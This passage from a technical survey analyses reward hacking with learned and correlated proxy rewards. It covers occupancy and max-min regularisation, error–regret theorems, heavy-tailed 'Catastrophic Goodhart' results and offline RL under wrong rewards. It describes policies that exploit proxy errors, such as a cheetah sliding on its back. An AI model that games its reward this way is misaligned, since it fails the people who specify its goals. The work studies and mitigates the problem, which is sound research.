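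The paper also proves that no action penalty in a broad family, which includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee in general that improving the penalised objective improves true reward over the reference policy. For any penalty in the family, there is a task and a correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true reward than the reference. An action penalty can still work well on a particular task, as the traffic results show.

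### Training against the worst reward that fits

ORPO optimises the proxy reward with a penalty for moving away from the states the reference policy visits. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They use max-min optimisation to look for the policy that does best under whichever of these rewards is worst for it.

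The adversary's choice has an exact formula. It gives low reward wherever the policy goes much more often than the reference, as far as the correlation allows. Substituting this choice leaves

$$\max_\pi \; r\,\hat g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}}) - \hat g^2}$$

Dividing by $r$ makes the weights comparable with ORPO's. For a proxy with a standard deviation of 1, the max-min weight is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ and ORPO's is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The two are close at $r = 0.9$ (0.48 and 0.44) but far apart at $r = 0.3$ (3.18 and 0.95).

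The max-min weight is over three times ORPO's at $r = 0.3$, but the two weights multiply different quantities, so their ratio doesn't measure how much stricter the max-min method is. ORPO penalises all movement away from the reference, while the max-min penalty first subtracts $\hat g^2$, the part of the movement that produced the proxy gain. Both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition, $\hat g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The two methods therefore guarantee an improvement over the reference for the same policies and differ only in how they rank policies. For $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gains are as follows.

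| Chi-squared divergence | ORPO's bound | Max-min bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Liu and colleagues also propose a linear version, which assumes that the true reward is a non-negatively weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the next car. The adversary can then change only the weights, which rules out many implausible rewards. A designer can also see which feature the adversary exploits.

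### Results, and an undertrained discriminator

In ORPO's original code, the discriminator gets only a few updates per round. Liu and colleagues found that it often underestimated how unusual a policy's behaviour was, so policies entered regions that the reference policy never visits, where the theorem gives no protection. They trained their own discriminators for much longer and reran ORPO with this change.

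In the next table, "worst" is the average reward under the adversary's choice, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Each environment uses the $r$ chosen for max-min training. True rewards for glucose are in thousands. The reference scores in traffic and glucose differ from those Laidlaw and colleagues report, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

| Method | Traffic: true | Traffic: worst | Pandemic: true | Pandemic: worst | Glucose: true | Glucose: worst |
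| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 | 0 | −79.7 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −5,310,000 | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | −799 | −13,500 | −11.06 | −4,460,000 | −48.3 | −8.8 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −63 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −11,900 | −9.90 | −682,000 | – | – |

The original ORPO clearly failed in the pandemic environment. Its policy raised the proxy reward from −12.01 to −10.61, but the true reward fell from −12.01 to −12.84, below the reference. With longer discriminator training, the policy incurred no political cost and beat the reference. In traffic, better estimates of the ratio also cut the time spent in unvisited regions from 0.038% to 0.018%, and the max-min policy spent no time there.

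Better estimates did not always increase true reward. With the longer-trained discriminator, ORPO did worse in traffic than with the original one, and its gridworld score fell from 9.10 to 7.96. The original ORPO also beat max-min on true reward in both environments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminator may still miss rare events. It found no unvisited states for any policy in the pandemic and glucose environments, either because there were none or because it failed to detect them.

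Max-min's worst-case scores are clearly better than ORPO's, but they are all negative. The reference policy averages zero under every reward the adversary can choose, so copying it would have scored better on the max-min objective than any trained policy in the table. Training therefore did not find the optimum of that objective. The gains in true reward are real, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Part of the problem may be that the discriminator's output is exponentiated, which lets a few very unusual states produce enormous worst-case losses.

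The linear version did better on its own narrower test, in which the adversary could only weight the proxy's features. Its worst-case scores were positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues gave the adversary the true reward's features, including commute time and political cost, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee depends on listing the right features, and the pandemic proxy was flawed in the first place because it left one out.

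The only comparison with a reward ensemble was on the language-model task. The ensemble raised the true score from the reference's 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO, even though it had the highest proxy score. This is evidence against relying on an ensemble alone for that task, but it doesn't show how ensembles and occupancy penalties compare for a robot. An ensemble could also supply the proxy for the max-min method.

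### Choosing $r$ without the true reward

Both algorithms need a value for $r$, or a penalty weight derived from it, and a designer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know what either should be. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the one with the best true reward, so their table overstates how well such a designer would do.

Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by the trained policy's own worst-case score, which doesn't need the true reward. This score favours higher values of $r$, because they give the adversary fewer options. The same traffic policy, trained at $r = 0.3$, scores −2,795 if the evaluation assumes $r = 0.1$ and −22 if it assumes $r = 0.9$. Even so, the method worked fairly well in traffic, the pandemic and glucose control, where it picked the value with the best or second-best true reward out of nine. The gridworld result is less clear. By the printed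 scores, $r = 0.2$ was the best choice, but Liu and colleagues used 0.4, which had the highest true reward. However, those scores leave out states that the reference policy never visits, and the policy trained at 0.4 spent much less time in those states.

A bad choice of $r$ can hurt performance. Liu and colleagues trained both methods at nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The next table shows how many of each method's nine policies beat the reference on true reward.

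| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Max-min | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

ORPO was tested here with only a narrow range of weights, which excluded the weight behind its good gridworld result. But its own theorem recommends these weights for those values of $r$. Excessive caution doesn't easily explain the failures at low $r$. A policy trained on the assumption of a weak correlation should stay close to the reference, yet max-min at $r = 0.1$ scored −169.3 in glucose, more than twice as bad as the reference's −79.7. Errors in the estimated ratio, or unstable training under a heavy penalty, seem more likely causes.

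Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour labelled with the true reward. With 100 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and the max-min weight is twice as large at the lower end as at the upper. Successive moments of a drive resemble each other, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent samples. Robots trained from preferences present a bigger difficulty, because people can say which clip they prefer but can't reliably score each time step.

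### A poor reference policy

Neither method helps much when the reference policy never does anything useful. If a policy can improve on the reference only by visiting states the reference never visits, the theorem doesn't cover any better policy. Chakraborty and colleagues objected to KL penalties because a robot that starts out flailing shouldn't stay close to its first policy, and the same objection applies to occupancy penalties.

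Even when the reference policy does visit the right states, the bound may not detect an improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where another policy beats the reference on both rewards and uses only states and actions that the reference visits, yet no policy has a positive bound. An agent that strictly follows the bound can then do no better than keep the reference policy.

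The pandemic results fit this pattern, although other explanations are possible. Training on the true reward raised the score by 9.61 points over the reference policy, while the best occupancy penalty raised it by 2.02. In glucose control, the reference policy left less room for improvement relative to its score. It scored 29,200 points below the policy trained on the true reward, and the best penalty reduced that gap to 4,200.

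## Theorems on when a regularised policy can still do badly

The bound for correlated proxies assumes that the designer knows how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. Usually the designer only knows the learned reward's average error on held-out data. A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret (the gap in true reward between the best policy and the trained one), because the trained policy may mostly behave in ways that are rare in the data.

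### Low error and high regret

Suppose a robot makes a single decision, to run or to slide. The true reward is 1 for running and 0 for sliding. In the data, the robot slides once in a thousand attempts. The learned reward is correct for running but is 2 for sliding, so its average error on the data is 0.002. A policy that maximises the learned reward always slides, and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

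Held-out comparisons would probably not reveal the mistake. About 0.2% of random pairs compare a run with a slide, so a test set of 700 comparisons would contain one or two such pairs.

A low enough error does guarantee low regret, but how low depends on the data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $|\hat R - R^*|$ over the data, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximises the learned reward. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which either policy uses an action more often than the data do. The regret splits into three parts:

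$$\big[J_{R^*}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\hat R}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - J_{R^*}(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; 2C\varepsilon$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward. The outer brackets are the learned reward's errors under the two policies, each at most $C\varepsilon$. In the example $C$ is 1,000, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. Conversely, for any fixed error $\varepsilon$ above zero, some datasets allow the worst regret, such as one in which the robot slides in a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the data. This combination of low error and high regret is called the error–regret mismatch. For long tasks the same argument works with occupancy measures and an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

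A KL penalty towards the policy that collected the data helps if the designer picks the right weight. The penalty multiplies the odds of sliding by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the learned advantage of sliding over running. Here $g$ is 1, so the robot slides 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.3% of the time at $\beta = 1$. But for any fixed $\beta$, a larger error on a rarer action defeats the penalty. The table gives the advantage that makes the robot slide 99% of the time at $\beta = 1$.

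| Share of slides in the data | Learned advantage of sliding | Average error on the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a thousand | 11.5 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 18.4 | 0.00002 |
| One in a billion | 25.3 | 0.00000003 |

As slides become rarer, the advantage needed grows only with the logarithm of their rarity, while the average error shrinks almost in proportion to their share. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves general versions of these results, including the one for regularised policies.

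More data doesn't necessarily help either. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study one-step decisions where the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the fitted reward's error on the compared pairs shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. But they also construct a problem with four actions where the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one.

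One noisy label can keep expected regret from vanishing even as the average error approaches zero. Suppose $n-1$ comparisons are between running and standing still, and one is between running and sliding. With a true reward gap of 1 between running and sliding, a Bradley–Terry teacher prefers sliding 27% of the time, and when it does, the fitted reward ranks sliding first. More comparisons of running with standing still reduce the average error but never correct that label, so the expected regret stays at 0.27 or more.

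Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to score a policy by a pessimistic estimate:

$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector and $v$ is a reference vector, which the estimate needs because comparisons reveal only differences. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the comparisons covered, $\lambda$ keeps the inverse finite, and $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For an action that appears in $m$ comparisons, the penalty shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt m$, so it stays large for an action compared only once, whatever $n$ is. In the four-action problem, this policy's regret falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

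The average error can also be misleadingly high. If a learned reward is 5 too high for both running and sliding, its average error is 5 but the robot still runs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, therefore subtract each reward's average over the reference policy's actions in the same state before measuring the error. They use the remaining error and coverage to bound regret for both greedy and pessimistic policies. Their setting also has one decision per episode. A cheetah's actions determine its next state, so an offset that varies between states would still draw it towards states where the learned reward is too high.

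### A rare and enormous reward

In these examples the penalty failed because $\beta$ was too small for the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some errors no $\beta$ is large enough. They write the proxy as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$ and ask how often very large errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$.

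Take a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for $x \ge 1$. The reference policy makes an error above one million once in $10^{12}$ attempts. Suppose a new policy does so once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$ to the average proxy reward. (The gain is really about 2,000, because errors above a million average two million.) The KL divergence is

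$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}} \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

Even with $\beta = 10{,}000$, the penalty is only about 200. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most about 0.001, so the policy is practically no better than the reference.

The general proof uses the same construction. The new policy raises the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$, where $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. With $c = 1{,}000$ and $t = 10^9$, the divergence is below 0.00003 nats. So for any target $M$ and any limit $\epsilon > 0$, some policy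 has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$. The closed form for the best KL-penalised policy doesn't apply, because its normalising constant is infinite at every $\beta$.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of decisions in which each action has a deterministic outcome and the return depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions, since the final state is the whole text. HalfCheetah gives reward throughout the episode, so it would meet the second condition only if its state also recorded the reward so far.

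They add that a KL penalty on occupancy measures has the same weakness. Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL. In the Pareto example it rises by $0.001^2/10^{-12}$, or one million, and its square root, which ORPO penalises, is 1,000. If the error's standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference is finite, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind ORPO limits the gain from errors to $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This limit fails in the example because a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 has infinite variance. For any exponent above 2, the variance is finite and the limit holds, but the KL problem remains.

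### Light tails and independent errors

With a light-tailed proxy, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises the average true reward without limit.

The closed form explains this result. The best policy multiplies the probability of each behaviour by $e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of $V$, so the agent gets as much true reward as if it had trained on $V$ at the same $\beta$. This argument requires $e^{X/\beta}$ to have a finite average at every $\beta$, as it does for normal and bounded errors. An error with an exponential tail is light-tailed under Kwa and colleagues' definition, but the average becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough,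 so the theorem seems to need a slightly stricter assumption.

Independence is a much bigger assumption, and an unbiased proxy is not enough to replace it. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample where $V$ follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It averages zero at every value of $V$. Yet strong selection for proxy reward finds almost only behaviour with $V$ between −1 and 1, because large errors happen nowhere else, and the average true reward can't keep rising. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because selection still favours higher $V$ within that range.)

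They then scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models for language, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens could have been light-tailed or heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing like the Pareto case. A policy that used the best sequence found in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

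These distributions are of the proxy rather than its error, so they suggest but don't prove that the error is light-tailed. The searches can also miss rare sequences. If the error is light-tailed, the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause, which Kwa and colleagues think is dependence between error and true reward. That seems likely for robots too. A cheetah that slides on its back for a high learned reward can't also be running, so the behaviour that produces the error also lowers the true reward.

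### Bounded reward outputs

Many reward networks in continuous control have bounded outputs. In STAR's online experiments, for example, each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so the heavy-tailed construction can't produce an unbounded gain.

By Pinsker's inequality, a policy's proxy return can exceed the reference policy's by at most the range of returns times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where the KL divergence compares the two policies over whole episodes. At 0.02 nats the limit is a tenth of the range, and it shrinks to zero with the divergence. But when the penalty applies to individual actions, the divergence adds up over an episode. At 0.02 nats per step, 1,000 steps come to 20 nats, and the inequality no longer rules out any return in the range.

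Bounding the outputs also doesn't fix the error–regret mismatch, since the first example of it used only rewards between 0 and 2. In a single step at $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of sliding by only 7.4, but over 50 steps the advantage can add up to 100. That is four times the advantage required for a one-in-a-billion slide in the table.

Bounding the reward can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward doesn't reflect the full size of huge gains or losses. Similarly, if a robot's penalty stops at −1, a broken leg could be penalised no more than a stumble.

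### Pessimism and coverage

The regret of a greedy policy includes the learned reward's error under that policy, so the data have to cover any policy that training might produce. Pessimism can remove this term. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage with a coefficient, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi$, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. For the robot whose reference policy slides once in a thousand attempts, the coefficient is 1.001 for a policy that always runs and 1,000 for one that always slides. A non-pessimistic method typically needs data in proportion to the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, while a pessimistic method needs data in proportion to the coefficient of the policy it should match.

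Huang and colleagues show that chi-squared regularisation gives the second kind of guarantee and that KL regularisation is too weak to do so. Their theorem treats a language model's whole answer as a single decision, so it doesn't directly apply to robots.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do cover long tasks. Their method, FREEHAND, learns from $N$ labelled pairs of trajectories, which are recordings of whole attempts:

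1. It fits a reward to the preferences.
2. It keeps every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best fit.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case gain over a reference distribution of trajectories, such as the one that produced half of the data.

The theorem assumes that the candidate rewards are bounded and include the true one, that the labels follow a known preference model, and that the method knows the robot's dynamics. (A second version learns the dynamics, at the cost of another coverage condition.) Write $G(\pi, r)$ for a policy's gain over the reference under reward $r$. With high probability the true reward is among those kept, and then

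$$G(\hat\pi, R^*) \;\ge\; \min_r G(\hat\pi, r) \;\ge\; \min_r G(\pi_{\text{tar}}, r) \;\ge\; G(\pi_{\text{tar}}, R^*) - C_r\, e$$

where $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ is the policy to match and $e$ bounds the error of the kept rewards on the labelled pairs. The coefficient $C_r$ is the largest ratio between a candidate reward's error on the target policy and its error on those pairs. The data don't have to cover $\hat\pi$, because the second step uses only the fact that $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case. If the target is the reference itself, $C_r$ is zero, so the trained policy is at least as good as the reference.

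The error $e$ shrinks like $\kappa/\sqrt N$, where $\kappa$ measures how uninformative the labels become when one trajectory is much better than the other. For the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if trajectory rewards range from 0 to 1, but about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. The number of comparisons the theorem requires grows with the square of $\kappa$, so its guarantee is not useful for the returns of a typical locomotion task.

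Coverage is also harder to achieve for whole trajectories. If the recorded robot picks one of two actions at random and the target always picks the first, that action is twice as likely under the target as in the data at each step. Over 50 steps, the target's trajectory is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely under the target as in the data. In the worst case, $C_r$ is the square root of that ratio, but $C_r$ can be far smaller when the candidate rewards have a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

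Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is not enough in their setting. For example, suppose the recordings contain only "A then B" and "B then A", in equal numbers, and the teacher always rates the two as equally good. Each action appears half the time at each step, but it is impossible to tell from the labels whether "A then A" is better or worse than "B then B".

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves a guarantee that needs only single-step coverage. In its setting, one policy generates both trajectories of every pair and chooses each action from the current state alone. This rules out the two-step example, because either the data contain "A then A", or they never contain A in the state where the second A is taken and single-step coverage fails. Zhan and colleagues' lower bound allows the two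 trajectories to come from different sources and requires coverage from only one.

Ren and Xie's method, OPAC, fits a per-step reward and a pessimistic critic together. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the critic can represent the value estimates that training produces. With per-step rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the preference model, its regret is about $H^2\sqrt{C_{sa}/n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of labelled pairs and $C_{sa}$ the largest single-step coverage ratio for the best policy. For 50 steps, a ratio of 2 and a regret of 5 out of a possible 50, the formula gives about 500,000 labelled pairs, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 on simulated robots. Benchmarks are evidently much easier than the worst case, so the formula is a poor guide to how many labels a given robot needs.

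Good coverage isn't enough if the objective gives too little information about individual steps. Suppose an attempt scores 1 only if every step succeeds, and the label shows only that score. For this setting, Ren and Xie construct tasks with deterministic dynamics and a coverage ratio of at most 2 where an expected regret below 1/8 needs at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts, with $H$ the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is 262,144 attempts. A sparse success label on a long assembly task could resemble this case.

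If existing comparisons are uninformative, a designer can ask for better ones without running the robot. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that asks for preferences between attempts simulated with a learned model of the environment. The method is optimistic when choosing informative comparisons but pessimistic about behaviour outside the recordings. The number of labels it needs still depends on how well those recordings cover the best policy.

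### Checks on a benchmark

Researchers can test some of these assumptions in a simulator, where the true reward $R^*$ is known. They can measure the error $\hat R - R^*$ on the reference policy's episodes and plot it against $R^*$. A correlation of zero wouldn't establish independence, since the error in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample is uncorrelated with the true reward but not independent of it. Researchers would also have to check whether the spread of the error changes with $R^*$.

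Sampling can't settle whether the tail is heavy, because ten thousand samples will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in $10^{12}$. A limit on the network's outputs is better evidence, because it also holds for behaviour that nobody has sampled.

Researchers can also choose a scripted teacher that satisfies the preference model. The Stoc teacher in *B-Pref* follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but the Mistake teacher doesn't, because it flips 10% of the labels. Researchers can test whether the reward network can represent the true reward by training it directly on the simulator's scores. A close fit supports the assumption, though only on the states they test.

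Coverage is harder to check, because estimates of density ratios can miss rare behaviour, as the undertrained discriminators in ORPO did. Researchers can partly test it using Zhan and colleagues' coefficient, $C_r$. They train a target policy on the true reward, then divide the learned reward's error on that policy, relative to the reference, by its error on the labelled pairs. This ratio is a lower bound on $C_r$, so a large value is a warning, but a small value doesn't establish good coverage because another candidate reward could give a larger ratio.

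Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to an algorithm that researchers can seldom run. Zhan and colleagues note that FREEHAND's search for the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general, and they suggest replacing its hard constraint on the rewards with a penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning as heuristic substitutes when the reward is a neural network.

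## Conservative offline algorithms on D4RL, where wrong rewards can still work

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the substitutes that Zhu and colleagues suggest, are offline algorithms, which train on a fixed dataset of recorded steps. Each step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the reward is learned, the stored rewards are the reward network's outputs, computed before training begins.

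This setup already blocks many exploits. The reward network scores only recorded steps, so a high reward for a cheetah lying on its face has no effect if no recording shows one. But the critic can still overrate an unrecorded action and move the policy towards it, which conservative algorithms try to prevent.

### Three ways to distrust an untried action

CQL (2020) adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

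$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The first part of the penalty is a soft maximum over all actions, estimated by sampling when actions are continuous. Suppose the recorded action in some state has an estimated value of 10 and an untried one has 12. The penalty lowers the untried action's value and raises the recorded action's value, with a gradient of magnitude $0.88\alpha$ on each. The usual loss can counteract this for the recorded action because there are data to fit, but nothing directly counteracts it for the untried action.

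IQL (2021) never asks the critic about untried actions. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, then $V$ is 5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then clones the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta u}$.

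TD3+BC (2021) leaves the critic alone and adds a cloning term (BC, for behavioural cloning) to the policy's objective in TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \|\pi(s)-a\|^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q|}$$

Because of the division by the average $|Q|$, doubling every learned reward has no effect, whereas it would with a KL penalty of fixed weight. But adding a constant to the reward does have an effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 1 per step adds 100 to every value estimate, which makes $\lambda$ smaller and the agent more imitative. Preference labels don't determine that constant, so it's worth choosing deliberately.

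All three methods keep the policy near recorded behaviour but, like STAR's conservative critic, they treat the reward network's scores for that behaviour as correct. A dataset can contain a million steps, while people typically compare only a few hundred pairs of clips, so the scores may be wrong for much of the dataset.

### Agents trained on the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents to test how much offline algorithms depend on the reward. They replaced the true reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. On D4RL they used Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, each with five datasets. The "random" data comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one and "expert" from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data, and "medium-replay"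 contains all the data a policy collected while training to the medium level.

The five algorithms included CQL, IQL and ATAC. ATAC, which is more explicitly pessimistic, trains its critic adversarially to find value estimates that fit the recorded data but give the policy a low value relative to the recorded behaviour. In the scores below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

| Algorithm and dataset | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
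| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATAC, hopper-random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| ATAC, hopper-medium | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| ATAC, hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| ATAC, hopper-medium-expert | 104.2 | 98.9 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| CQL, hopper-medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
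| CQL, halfcheetah-medium | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| CQL, halfcheetah-random | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

The hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays upright, so the negated reward penalises it for staying upright. ATAC agents trained on hopper-medium with the negated reward still stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 for agents trained on the true reward and 457 for the policy that generated the dataset.

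The second column of scores is an important control because, for the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded steps in which the robot falls. With those steps removed from walker2d-medium, CQL scores just as badly with the true reward as with a wrong one, so its low scores there are not evidence that it needs a correct reward. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become unstable when no recorded episode has a definite end.

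IQL's robustness has a simpler explanation, which is that it reduces to cloning when the reward is zero. Every action then has the same value, so IQL gives each one a weight of 1. On hopper-medium, IQL scored 53.1 with zero rewards and plain cloning scored 53.3. ATAC scored 94.0 on the same dataset, far better than cloning.

The experiments somewhat overstate how well the wrong rewards work, because Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward using the true score, which a designer with only a learned reward doesn't have. Tuning chose one of the two most pessimistic of ATAC's four settings on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets with negated rewards, compared with 8 with the true reward.

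### Why the hopper stays up

Li and colleagues explain ATAC's results by pessimism combined with a bias in the recordings. A pessimistic critic gives a low value to any action that eventually leads out of the recorded states, even if the action itself looks familiar. With zero rewards, staying within the recordings forever is worth 0, whereas ATAC's settings allow value targets as low as −200. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

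$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde R}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ wherever the data contain nothing}$$

where $\tilde R$ is whatever reward the dataset contains. They call the constraint's effect a survival instinct. The proof covers ATAC and several other methods, though not CQL or IQL.

Whether this helps depends on what the recordings contain. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls. Once the falls are deleted, a robot that starts to topple is about to enter states the data doesn't cover, so the agent has to keep hopping to stay within the data. On hopper-medium, a recording's true return is almost proportional to its length. Expert recordings have a different helpful bias, since an agent can stay within them only by behaving like an expert.

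HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the cheetah runs, so staying close to the recorded behaviour doesn't favour good running. With wrong rewards, agents mostly did no better than the recorded policy. That still gives a score of 43 on halfcheetah-medium, where the recorded policy runs reasonably well, but almost nothing on halfcheetah-random.

Some robot-arm tasks behaved like Hopper. Li and colleagues collected 110 attempts for each of 15 Meta-World tasks, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it, and tested the agents on new goals. With wrong rewards, ATAC generally did at least as well as cloning. The bias here came partly from a change they made to the environment, which was to end an episode when the robot succeeded. The algorithms treat a successful ending as a state where the agent can stay forever. In the original environment, successes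 and failures are equally long, and Li and colleagues say such data generally lack the bias.

### Which tasks can test a learned reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had noticed the problem a few months earlier and used it to sort the benchmarks. They trained agents on 17 D4RL tasks with the true reward, with a constant reward of zero, and with a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. They used advantage-weighted regression, which also clones recorded actions with exponential weights.

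The study measured how much an agent loses without the true reward. It divided the gap between the true-reward score and the best alternative's score by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst alternative's score. The alternatives include a random policy. The selected results below are raw returns averaged over three runs.

| Task | Loss | True reward | Zero reward | Average reward | Random policy |
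| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 2.5% | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 |
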